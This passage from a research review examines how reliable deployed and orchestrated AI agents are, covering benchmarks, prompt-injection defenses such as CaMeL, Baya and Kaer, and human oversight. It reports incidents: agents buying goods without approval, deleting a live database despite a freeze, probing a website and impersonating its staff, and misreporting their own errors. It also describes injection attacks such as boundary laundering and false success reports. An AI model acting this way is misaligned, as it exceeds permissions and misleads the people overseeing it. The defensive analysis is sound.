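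The cost is that a fixed workflow handles only the requests its designers expected. Suppose a share a of requests fits the workflow and the workflow's plan is right for those with probability w. A model planner gets the plan right with probability q on any request. If both have equally good executors, the fixed workflow does better when

a·w > q

With w = 0.98 and q = 0.80, the workflow succeeds more often if more than about 82% of requests fit it. With a better planner (q = 0.95), more than about 97% would have to fit. These values are invented, but they show why fixed plans suit insurance approvals better than web browsing, where sites differ and change without notice. They also suggest that fixed plans should lose some of their advantage as models get better at planning. But the comparison leaves out how much harm each failure does. A workflow that recognizes an unfamiliar request can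 send it to a person, while a planner may write a confident plan for it and start work.

Engineers can also restrict what the agent can do without constraining its plan. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses failures in a company's computer systems and proposes a repair, which an engineer then carries out. Three teams ran agents in isolated or simulated environments, and another put a layer of its own software between the agent and the live system. In the hotel example, payment software that refused any charge above the employee's limit would have blocked the $414 payment no matter how the planner had arranged the subtasks.

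Restricting an agent's actions has a different drawback from fixing its plan. A read-only agent can investigate an unexpected problem in any order, but it can't finish the job, so a person has to spend some of the time it saved acting on its advice. Restrictions can also fail. One team gave each agent the same permissions as the employee using it, and found that agents could get around these limits when the tools and documents they used had conflicting permissions.

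Pan and colleagues conclude that organizations knowingly trade capability for control. The wider survey partly supports this, since prototypes and research systems ran for more steps than deployed ones. Builders may allow more steps while they test what a model can do, then tighten the limit before other people depend on the system. The difference could also arise because ambitious projects are less likely to be deployed.

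Staufer and colleagues found that people configure enterprise agents in detail but often let them run without any involvement once an event such as a new email starts them. The rules written during setup then have to cover whatever arrives later. On HubSpot's platform, actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it.

### Newer surveys and adoption figures

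Models have improved a lot since Pan and colleagues finished their interviews, so engineers may trust them with more now. Newer evidence suggests that companies remain cautious, at least in software development. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) asked participants from 12 companies about the most advanced use of AI in their regular production work. Seven companies used assistants for jobs like writing, explaining and debugging code. Four gave agents bounded tasks, such as reviewing a proposed change or analyzing logs, and participants there did not report agents completing a whole stage of development by themselves. One company was a level higher on the study's scale, and none had reached the top two levels.

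The companies differed more in whether they could limit what an agent saw and produced than in whether they had capable agents. Some participants found it faster to write unusual code from scratch than to check generated code line by line. Others feared losing track of their own software as agents produced code faster than people could review it. Twelve companies are too few to show a trend, and the study used a different scale from the 2025 step counts.

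Testing was not routine either. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 companies that sell AI products, all linked to one startup accelerator. The companies answered between December 2025 and January 2026. Sixteen had problems with unstable or inconsistent output. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, nine relied on people inspecting a small set of examples, and only three had structured test sets that ran automatically. The products weren't necessarily agents, but an agent's maker would need at least structured testing to know how often its planner fails.

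Recruiting beyond professional networks also causes problems, because respondents may lack relevant experience. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) recruited 55 of its 80 respondents through Prolific, a service that supplies survey participants. It excluded nine other people because their answers didn't show that they had built software-engineering agents.

Adoption figures are much easier to find than reliability figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the share of surveyed organizations that use AI at 88% but described their use of agents as early. A McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, which Staufer and colleagues cite with a warning about hype and conflicts of interest, found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su and Esposito, 2026) cites a Gartner forecast that 40% of business applications would include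 task-specific agents by 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. Regular use, experimentation and forecasts are not comparable measures of adoption, and none of these figures separates orchestrated systems from single agents.

Companies' usage figures also don't measure reliability, since people may keep using an agent that often fails if they can spot its mistakes quickly and try again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that more than 5 million people used Codex each week, over a million of them for work other than software development. Microsoft also reports growing adoption of hosted agents on Foundry, but in October 2026 it still listed the platform's features for storing an agent's state and keeping long jobs running as previews. Previews come with no service guarantee, and Microsoft doesn't recommend them for production work.

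## How reliable deployed browsing and task agents have been

Standard tests measure how often agents finish a job, even when their makers disclose little about the design. Most of these tests measure only the result, not how the agent divided the work, so nearly all the evidence here is about agents in general rather than orchestration specifically.

### Live websites

Testers can run a browsing agent on saved copies of web pages or on live sites. Saved pages make a test repeatable, but live sites have the pop-ups, redesigns and sold-out products that agents meet in use. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) used live sites for Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 realistic tasks on 136 websites, and people judged whether each agent had completed the task. Human judges suit live tests because the right answer can change. The cheapest flight on Monday may have sold out by Tuesday,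 and a program that compared the agent's choice with a stored answer would then mark a correct choice as wrong.

Agents did far worse on Online-Mind2Web than on WebVoyager, an older web test. OpenAI had reported a WebVoyager score of 87% for the model behind its Operator agent, according to *Computer Use Gains Momentum*, and scores like that had made web agents seem to need little further improvement. On Online-Mind2Web, many recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, though Operator and Claude 3.7 with computer use did.

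*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports later runs of the same tasks, with 12 models in two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use, and the costs varied widely. GPT-5 in SeeAct had the highest score, 42.3%, and cost $171 for the full set of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% in Browser-Use for $1,577 and 36.7% in SeeAct for $246. Chance could explain the difference between its two scores, which is ten tasks out of 300, but Browser-Use cost over six times as much. These are 2025 models, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do on the same sites.

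### Computer use and office work

OSWorld tests agents on tasks in real desktop and web applications. In the original version, a program checks the computer after each task, for instance to see whether a file has the right contents. Operator's model scored 38.1% on that version at its release in January 2025. By June 2026, scores in a table published by R&D World (2026) ranged from 78.7% for GPT-5.5 to 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but corrections to the tasks are unlikely to explain most of a rise that large.

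OSWorld 2.0, a newer version, leaves more room for improvement. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. At Astra's score, more than a quarter of jobs would fail. Few people will watch an agent work for 40 minutes, so users may have to work out afterward which jobs failed.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe GDPx, a test of 206 office and professional tasks that they built with 14 specialist data companies. The fields include finance, law, chip design and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall in November, but Kan and colleagues called it bad at software engineering, so the overall ranking could mislead a company that wants an agent for one department. GDPx also deliberately omits industries such as government and real estate to focus on fields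 where its makers expect the strongest models to matter most, so it isn't a sample of ordinary office work.

### One success and five successes

A benchmark score usually describes an agent's average success on a single attempt. Someone who gives an agent the same job every week needs to know how likely it is to succeed every time. For example, two agents would both average 90% if agent A had a 90% chance of completing any task, while agent B always completed the same 90 tasks out of 100 and always failed the other ten.

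| Agent | Success on one attempt | Success on all five attempts | At least one success in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 59% | 99.999% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Researchers call the third column pass^k and the last pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. The two agents suit different work, although an ordinary leaderboard would rank them equal. Agent A is better for work that a program can check, such as a Lean proof, because it will succeed within a few tries. Agent B is better for filing expenses, since its users can learn which ten jobs not to give it.

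### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the most thorough study of repeated runs. It covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each of 165 GAIA questions and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench five times. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and can issue refunds or change bookings in a database. The Princeton team left out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

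The team also reworded each request five ways, changed details such as date formats in the tools, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. At the end of each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. This produced twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What the measures cover | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same actions in the same order and cost the same | Outcomes varied in every model; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
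| Robustness | How much accuracy drops when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the request | Most models coped with failures and new formats; rewording still caused trouble for many |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Confidence became more realistic overall, but on GAIA it got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

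An agent that completes 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check. To check only the doubtful results, a planner would need its executors to report higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, and this aspect of predictability did not improve on GAIA.

To score the consistency of outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues take the share p of runs in which the agent completed a task and calculate

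(2p − 1)²

then average this over all tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures. Three successes out of five score 0.04. With only five runs, luck flatters an inconsistent agent slightly: one that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2, although its score over many runs would approach zero.

Overall reliability, measured as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little over the two years, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

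The measure probably exaggerates the gap, though, because an old model that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent. If a newer model completes the task in two runs out of five, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04, even though it is more useful. Most models also scored almost perfectly when tools broke or formats changed, which left those scores little room to rise. Even so, agents that can complete a task often fail it on another try. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it, so agents with ordinary settings may vary more.

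Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. They also suggest that agents need more stable planning, because the order of actions changed between runs. But every model ran as a single agent, in one harness per benchmark, so the study doesn't show whether a separate planner would reduce the variation. A planner could also increase it, since engineers interviewed in 2025 said they specified a fixed workflow themselves partly because agents' plans changed.

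The overall score excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that did the worst kind of harm in one run out of 100 would still score 0.99 on the combined safety measure. For agents that keep memories or act on the outside world, a September 2026 survey, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adds two qualities to the Princeton measures, recoverability (roughly, whether people can repair the damage) and governability (roughly, whether they can stay in control). It also notes that an agent's rank in tests can depend on the choice of tasks and judge.

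### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures whether agents can do work that people have paid for. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields from the freelance site Upwork, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The work includes product models, floor plans, animations and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

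| Results published | Agent's model or product | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, the best at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On a set of 240 projects, the best agent went from 6 acceptable deliverables to 99 in just over a year. That is very fast progress, but the agent's work was still unacceptable on more than half of the projects.

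The setup changed along with the models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how the agents behind the July scores were run. Claude models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, each with an added tool for operating graphical programs. The agents had up to 24 hours and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. A second agent, the critic, opened the finished files, compared them with the client's brief and sent the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The critic is a verifier, and nothing in the setup required a planner. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results but reported no scores for runs without it.

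Human evaluators were necessary, at least in July, because an automated judge scored new models much higher than people did. The judge had been adjusted to match human ratings of earlier models, but it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 6.25% and 8.33% from people. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a bathroom design with realistic pictures, and the agent made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model underneath was crude and untextured. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have approved the work. When an executor returns a screenshot and a positive summary, an orchestrator also has to open the file to find this kind of fault.

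Agents' success rate on the index didn't fall as the time a person would need for the task rose. This need not contradict the chain formula, in which longer tasks fail more often, because the formula measures length by the agent's steps, not a person's hours. Current models can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

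### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on jobs its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. The graders used the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

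GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities, when the cause was its own mistake. A planner that received this conclusion without the experiment's settings would have had no evidence of the error.

Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with six models and reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

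Epoch AI dropped making a basic chart from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task in its daily work. Removing tasks from a test once agents can do them will always make agents look somewhat worse than they are across the whole job.

### Agents that bought, deleted or probed

In early 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, gave Operator an address and asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. The agent needed access to grocery delivery accounts for its search. It then ordered eggs without Fowler's approval, and they arrived at his door. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* gives the cost as $31.43.

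Operator's confirmation step failed. In its launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI said Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action, including submitting an order. OpenAI also said at launch that it had built Operator to hand control back to the user when it got stuck, but that doesn't help when the agent buys the wrong thing without getting stuck. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It promised stricter confirmation rules and better detection of ambiguous requests. The word "occasionally" suggests that OpenAI knew of other cases, though it gave no rate.

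There is no evidence that a handoff caused the purchase. OpenAI said Operator runs on one new model, according to Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*, but did not disclose the model's architecture. This doesn't rule out a planner, because one model can fill two roles, as in Agent-E. AARP reported that a later product, ChatGPT agent, asks permission before purchases, lets users interrupt at any time and refuses some risky jobs such as bank transfers. If the model decides whether a step counts as a purchase, a wrong decision could let it buy something without asking.

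In the second, more damaging case, Replit's programming agent deleted a user's live database in July 2025 despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues cite the incident as a failure of reliability. The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes, but the freeze existed only as text in the agent's context, and the agent still had permission to alter the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, a fix that does not depend on the agent following instructions. Public accounts do not connect the deletion to a planner or a lost message between agents.

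Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in October 2026, over three separate events, agents in an outside company's alignment test tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. They reached no private data, but whatever limits the testers had set evidently didn't keep the agents away from other people's systems. Epoch AI published an incident report, and the summary in *Our latest work* doesn't attribute the behavior to orchestration.

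Magentic-One had an account suspended after repeated login attempts. The incident is unusual among known ones because the system's planner-executor split is public. But a single agent might also have kept trying to log in, so the split may not have caused the suspension.

Incidents like these show what can go wrong but not how often. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many purchases Operator made correctly, and users probably don't tell newspapers about small mistakes, such as a $5 order of the wrong eggs.

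### Separating orchestration from everything else

A new product usually comes with a new model, new tools and a new harness, and any of these, or a larger budget, could explain a higher score. For example, the July results on the Remote Labor Index combined newer models with new harnesses, a critic and more generous resources. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard controlled for the model by running the same one in two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use. This still doesn't isolate the effect of orchestration, because the two harnesses differ in more than how they plan.

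Some developers hold the model fixed and change the number of agents. In figures collected by R&D World, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp alone and 93.3% as a team, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team. The Mythos 5 team therefore failed about 44% less often than the single agent. These results count against the rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. But the table doesn't include token counts, so a larger token budget may explain much of the gap, as it may have in Anthropic's earlier comparison.

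To compare how often models cause unwanted outcomes while using a computer, OpenAI ran them all in the same generic harness, without the automatic review and confirmation rules that protect users of Codex and ChatGPT Work. GPT-6 Astra did best. This setup makes the comparison between models fairer, but OpenAI's customers don't normally use the system that was tested.

ChatGPT Work would allow a better test because its main agent can work alone or delegate to subagents. A tester could run each job at least five times each way, with the same model, tools and token budget. The difference in how often all runs of a job succeed would measure how much delegation adds to reliability in a deployed product, which none of the scores above measure.

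## Hostile content and designs that contain it

In most of those tests, nobody was trying to make the agent fail. On the open web, anyone who can post a review, a forum comment or an advertisement can write text that a browsing agent may read. Below, the tests of CaMeL teams and a system called Kaer cover orchestration directly, while the evidence on website agents, Chrome and attack rates concerns agents in general.

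### How planted text reaches the planner

A browsing agent chooses its next action based on a context that contains both the user's request and the content of the page. Anthropic points out that any page, embedded document, advertisement or script can carry a malicious instruction, and that a browser agent can click, fill in forms and download files. The agent often works in the user's logged-in accounts, so when it obeys a malicious instruction, it acts with the user's permissions.

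Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, distinguish two kinds of harm. In control-flow hijacking, the agent does something outside its task, such as sending private data to a stranger. In outcome manipulation, the agent carries out its task but gets a bad result, such as buying a counterfeit because of a seller's text. Most of the designs below address only hijacking.

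Hostile content can affect a planner that never opens a web page. If an executor's summary repeats a planted instruction, the planner receives it as an ordinary result and may turn it into a subtask for another agent. That agent may have access to company records that the browsing agent lacked. This helps explain why corrupting the planner usually did more harm than corrupting the executor in tests by Dong and colleagues.

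Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, demonstrated this with an orchestrator, an agent that read a database of job applicants and an agent that sent messages. The user asked for a summary to be sent to a colleague on Slack. Text planted in the database passed through the summary into the orchestrator's instruction to the messaging agent, which then also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. All three agents had defenses against injection that worked as designed, but the messaging agent treated every instruction from the orchestrator as trusted. The handoff therefore turned untrusted text into a trusted instruction, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering.

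### How often attacks succeed

The newest published rates are much lower than those from early 2026, but they come from different tests.

| Model | Test conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent in Anthropic's own software, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same test, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
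| Claude Fable 5 | Same test, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same interface, no safeguards, 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same interface, with safeguards, 200 attempts | 57.1% |

The February figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's summary of an Anthropic system card. The other figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, which draws on the July system card for Opus 5. Gray Swan is an outside security firm, but its test isn't limited to browsing. Robustness against injection also improved in Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on its system card.

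Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. The number of attempts also matters. If every attempt against Opus 4.6 had the same 17.8% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always have produced a success. But more than a fifth of the attacks still failed after 200 attempts, so some situations must be much safer than others, and an attacker can look for the less safe ones.

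These rates describe models and their safeguards, not planner-executor teams. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. This is a reason to limit what an agent can do after an attack succeeds.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

In a plan-then-execute design, a planner that has seen only the user's request decides which tool calls the task needs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) adds a runtime monitor that allows or denies each call and can remove tools after the agent reads untrusted content.

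Chow and colleagues applied the idea to websites in a system called Baya. Before any user arrives, developers list the operations for each site, such as searching for products, with the inputs each one needs and the errors it can return. A model turns the user's request into a Python program that uses only those operations, and tests it on simulated responses. A separate engine then runs the program on the live site. Text from the site can fill in a value or select a branch that the program already contains, but it can't add an operation.

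No injection influenced Baya's behavior in 84 attack cases with each of three models. A step-by-step agent was influenced in 25.5% of cases when it used only a browser and in 16.2% when it could also call Baya's operations. The step-by-step agents rarely completed the attacks, with none completed in 11 of 12 combinations of agent, model and site, and 5.6% in the other. Baya's main advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack.

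Baya also completed more ordinary tasks, 77.8% compared with 66.7% for the step-by-step agent with the same operations. It used about twice as many tokens and could rewrite a failed program up to three times, which may explain part of the gain. Its lead over the better step-by-step agent was 23 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 2 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Baya took an average of 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the step-by-step agent. On a forum containing attacks, Baya with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61% of the users' tasks, while the step-by-step agent with the same operations completed 92%.

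The design doesn't prevent outcome manipulation: a planted review could still change which hotel a program selects. It also can't handle a request such as "do whatever my boss's email says", because the email determines the steps. Someone has to prepare every site, too. Chow and colleagues prepared four by hand, including a forum whose own programming interface covered only a third of the tasks.

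Fixing a planner's list of subtasks in advance doesn't give the same protection. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that an attack remains possible if a model reads the live page to decide how to carry out each step. If the fixed plan is to search, book and file expenses, a browsing executor could still click something it shouldn't during the booking. Baya avoids this because its executor is ordinary code.

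### Tracking where data came from

An agent can follow the correct sequence of steps and still send the right document to the wrong person. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, therefore protects the data as well as the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send Bob the meeting time. A privileged model, which receives only this request, writes a short program that fetches the messages, gets the address extracted and sends the email. A quarantined model with no tools extracts the address from the messages, and the privileged model never receives its answer. The software running the program labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks those labels and allows or denies the call.

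Planted text that replaces Bob's address can't add a step to the program, but the email could still go to the wrong person. A policy that allows only trusted recipients would stop this, but it would also reject Bob's real address, which came from the same untrusted channel. Data protection therefore depends on how good the policies are, and strict ones block legitimate work. The policy checks also come late, so a plan may do hours of work before its last step is denied. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program before it starts, for example to confirm that an approval comes before a risky action.

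*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as performing comparably to an undefended agent on the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of injection attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in performance in teams of agents. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, giving every agent CaMeL lowered success by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by 13.4 points with the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They used no data policies, so these losses come from separating the plan from the data. Most failures occurred because the program couldn't add a step when a result showed that one was needed. In some failures, a subagent returned data for the wrong period and the parent's program continued with it.

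To prevent boundary laundering, Peters-Gill and colleagues developed multi-CaMeL, which divides each handoff into an instruction and a set of labeled values. The receiving planner reads only the instruction, and the software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Multi-CaMeL lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average. They also adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL.

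Most of that reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no extra protection, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks adapted to it might succeed. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee holds only where it correctly tracks which values depend on untrusted data, and the tracking software it inherits from CaMeL can miss some of these dependencies.

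Another system, Untrusted Content Masking, covers the parts of a web page that third parties wrote so that the browsing agent doesn't see them. A separate model reads those parts and returns only values of a permitted type. Chow and colleagues tested the system on GitLab, a code-sharing site, where it blocked all 48 attacks, as Baya did. It completed 75% of ordinary tasks, compared with Baya's 93%, and cost about $4 per task. It also needs masking rules for each site.

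### Checking each action

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's choice to let the planning model read the page and to check the actions it proposes. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and approves or vetoes it. The critic sees only a description of the action, not unfiltered web content, so text on the page can't reach it directly. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and tries again, and it can return control to the user if it keeps failing.

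Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A checker that never receives page content must approve additions to either list. The first release had only the second list. Another model scans pages for injections, and Chrome asks the user to confirm sensitive steps.

The site lists are firm limits if the checker chooses them well, but the critic's approval depends on a model's judgment. An action can also fit the user's goal and still be wrong. If a planted review led the planner to choose a worse hotel, the critic could still approve the booking because it matched the request. Parker doesn't report attack rates or how often the critic blocks legitimate actions, so nobody outside Google can compare this design with CaMeL on either measure. Parker describes a planner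 and a verifier but doesn't mention a separate executor agent.

Researchers have proposed other ways to check an agent's actions. *PlanGuard* (2026) compares them with a plan from an isolated planner, which requires two extra model calls. In *ActGuard* (2026), the agent predicts which tools it might plausibly use next, and the system compares the agent's next action with that prediction. *ActGuard* avoids a full plan because the task may change as results arrive. However, the agent bases its prediction on everything it has read so far, so planted text could influence the prediction too.

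### Replanning without reading the executor's words

A planner that can't change its plan can't follow an injected instruction, but it also can't respond to a redesigned page or a broken tool. To replan, it needs information about what went wrong, and the agent that has it has also read the hostile content. As a compromise, Baya returns only error messages that its trusted interface generates. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to teams.

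Kaer trusts the orchestrator, the planner and the tools, but not the agents that carry out subtasks. The user chooses which capabilities the job may use, and each agent has a list of other agents that may receive its output. A gateway blocks any tool call outside the current subtask's permissions. Subtasks run one at a time, and agents can't message each other.

When a subtask fails, the planner receives one or more of 13 standard reasons, such as "information not found", but none of the agent's own text. It can respond with seven kinds of repair, including rerunning the subtask, rewording it, giving it to another agent or inserting a new one. It can't change finished subtasks, and the orchestrator rejects any plan that breaks the permissions. In the hotel example, the booking executor could report that an earlier result contradicts what appears at checkout. The planner could then order a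 new price check, but it would not receive the real price of $414 from the report.

Mallick and colleagues built 14 tasks that require replanning and replaced the file-reading agent with a malicious one. This is a harsher test than a planted web page, because the attacker controls everything the agent reports. They tested each system with 70 ordinary runs and 820 attacks per model. ControlValve, an earlier defense, fixes the permitted order of agents and a set of rules before work starts.

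| System | GPT-5.6 Sol: tasks completed / attacks blocked | GPT-5.6 Terra: tasks completed / attacks blocked | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: tasks completed / attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 91% / 35% | 79% / 48% | 84% / 50% |
| ControlValve | 54% / 70% | 34% / 80% | 54% / 79% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 74% / 76% | 60% / 76% | 51% / 72% |
| Kaer | 64% / 92% | 66% / 88% | 41% / 80% |

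Replacing free text with standard reasons blocked more attacks with every model. Its effect on ordinary tasks was less consistent, and 70 runs of 14 tasks are too few to measure it well. Kaer scored 13 to 43 points lower than Magentic-One on task success. Many of its failures happened because an agent had found where the missing data was but had no standard reason it could use to tell the planner.

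Preventing the planner from seeing results also hides bad work from it. In one type of attack, the malicious agent skipped its subtask and reported success. This worked in 34% of attempts against Kaer with GPT-5.6 Sol and never against Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply. Planted instructions could also reach later agents inside a result reported as successful, since Kaer restricts only failure reports.

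Mallick and colleagues then added a verifier that reads each result reported as successful and can reject it for the same standard reasons. When the malicious agent always reported success, the verifier raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 97% with both GPT models. In runs without an attack, it raised the number completed from 29 to 38 out of 70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which often reported faulty work as finished.

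A malicious agent can still lie about why it failed. If it claims to lack some input, the planner may send it another agent's output. The permissions and a limit on the number of repairs restrict this attack but don't prevent it, as Mallick and colleagues acknowledge. If a repair needs a capability outside the user's original list, Kaer prompts the user to authorize it, and the request may be based on a false report that the user has to judge.

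## What is known about human oversight of these systems

When an agent asks for permission, a person becomes the last safeguard. This only works if the person notices what is wrong, but studies of people checking agents' plans, actions and results suggest that they often don't. Some of this evidence comes from Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which has an orchestrator and executors, but most of the rest concerns agents in general, especially programming agents.

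A person can step in at several points. The table shows these points for the hotel booking, where the employee set a $400 limit, an executor reported a price of $360 without tax, and the stay cost $414.

| Point | What the person can catch | What the person can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Editing or approving the plan | A booking step that leaves out the price limit | How an executor will read a page it hasn't opened yet |
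| Confirming a risky action | A charge of $414, if the prompt also shows the limit | An earlier mistake that the prompt doesn't mention |
| Watching the run | An executor copying a price that excludes tax | Anything that happens while the person looks away |
| Interrupting the run | A wrong choice, before other steps depend on it | An action that has already gone through |
| Reviewing the result or trace | A receipt that doesn't match the reported price | A mistake that appears in neither |

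### A person in the team

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype that adapts Magentic-One for use with a person. The orchestrator can assign steps to the user as well as to the browsing, programming and file agents.

The user and the orchestrator plan together. If the request is unclear, the orchestrator asks a question. It then writes a plan in plain language that names an agent for each step. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. If the orchestrator later decides to replan, it must get the user's approval again, which Plan-and-Act's planner does not need. But an executor can misread a page while following the approved plan. Because the plan has not changed, the user is not asked to approve it again.

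Before each action, a component called the action guard decides whether to ask the user for approval. Developers label some types of action, such as uploading a file, as always irreversible, and these always need approval. Others, such as scrolling, never do. Clicking a button can open a menu or place an order, so a language model judges each case and may misjudge it. The user can also pause the run at any time and take over the browser.

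To estimate how much a helpful person improves results, Mozannar and colleagues had a language model play the user on 162 GAIA questions. Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of them alone, using GPT-4o. It completed 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a model stronger than GPT-4o, and 51.9% with one that ran on GPT-4o but had notes on how to solve each question. The system asked the user with notes for help on only 10% of tasks, which suggests that even infrequent help can substantially improve results.

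The simulated user also gave the final answer whenever the system had none, which happened on 18% of tasks. If most of those answers were right, they would explain most of the 21.6-point gain. Simulated users read everything and never get tired. The experiment therefore shows the value of help from someone who knows the task, but not whether a real person would notice that the agents needed it.

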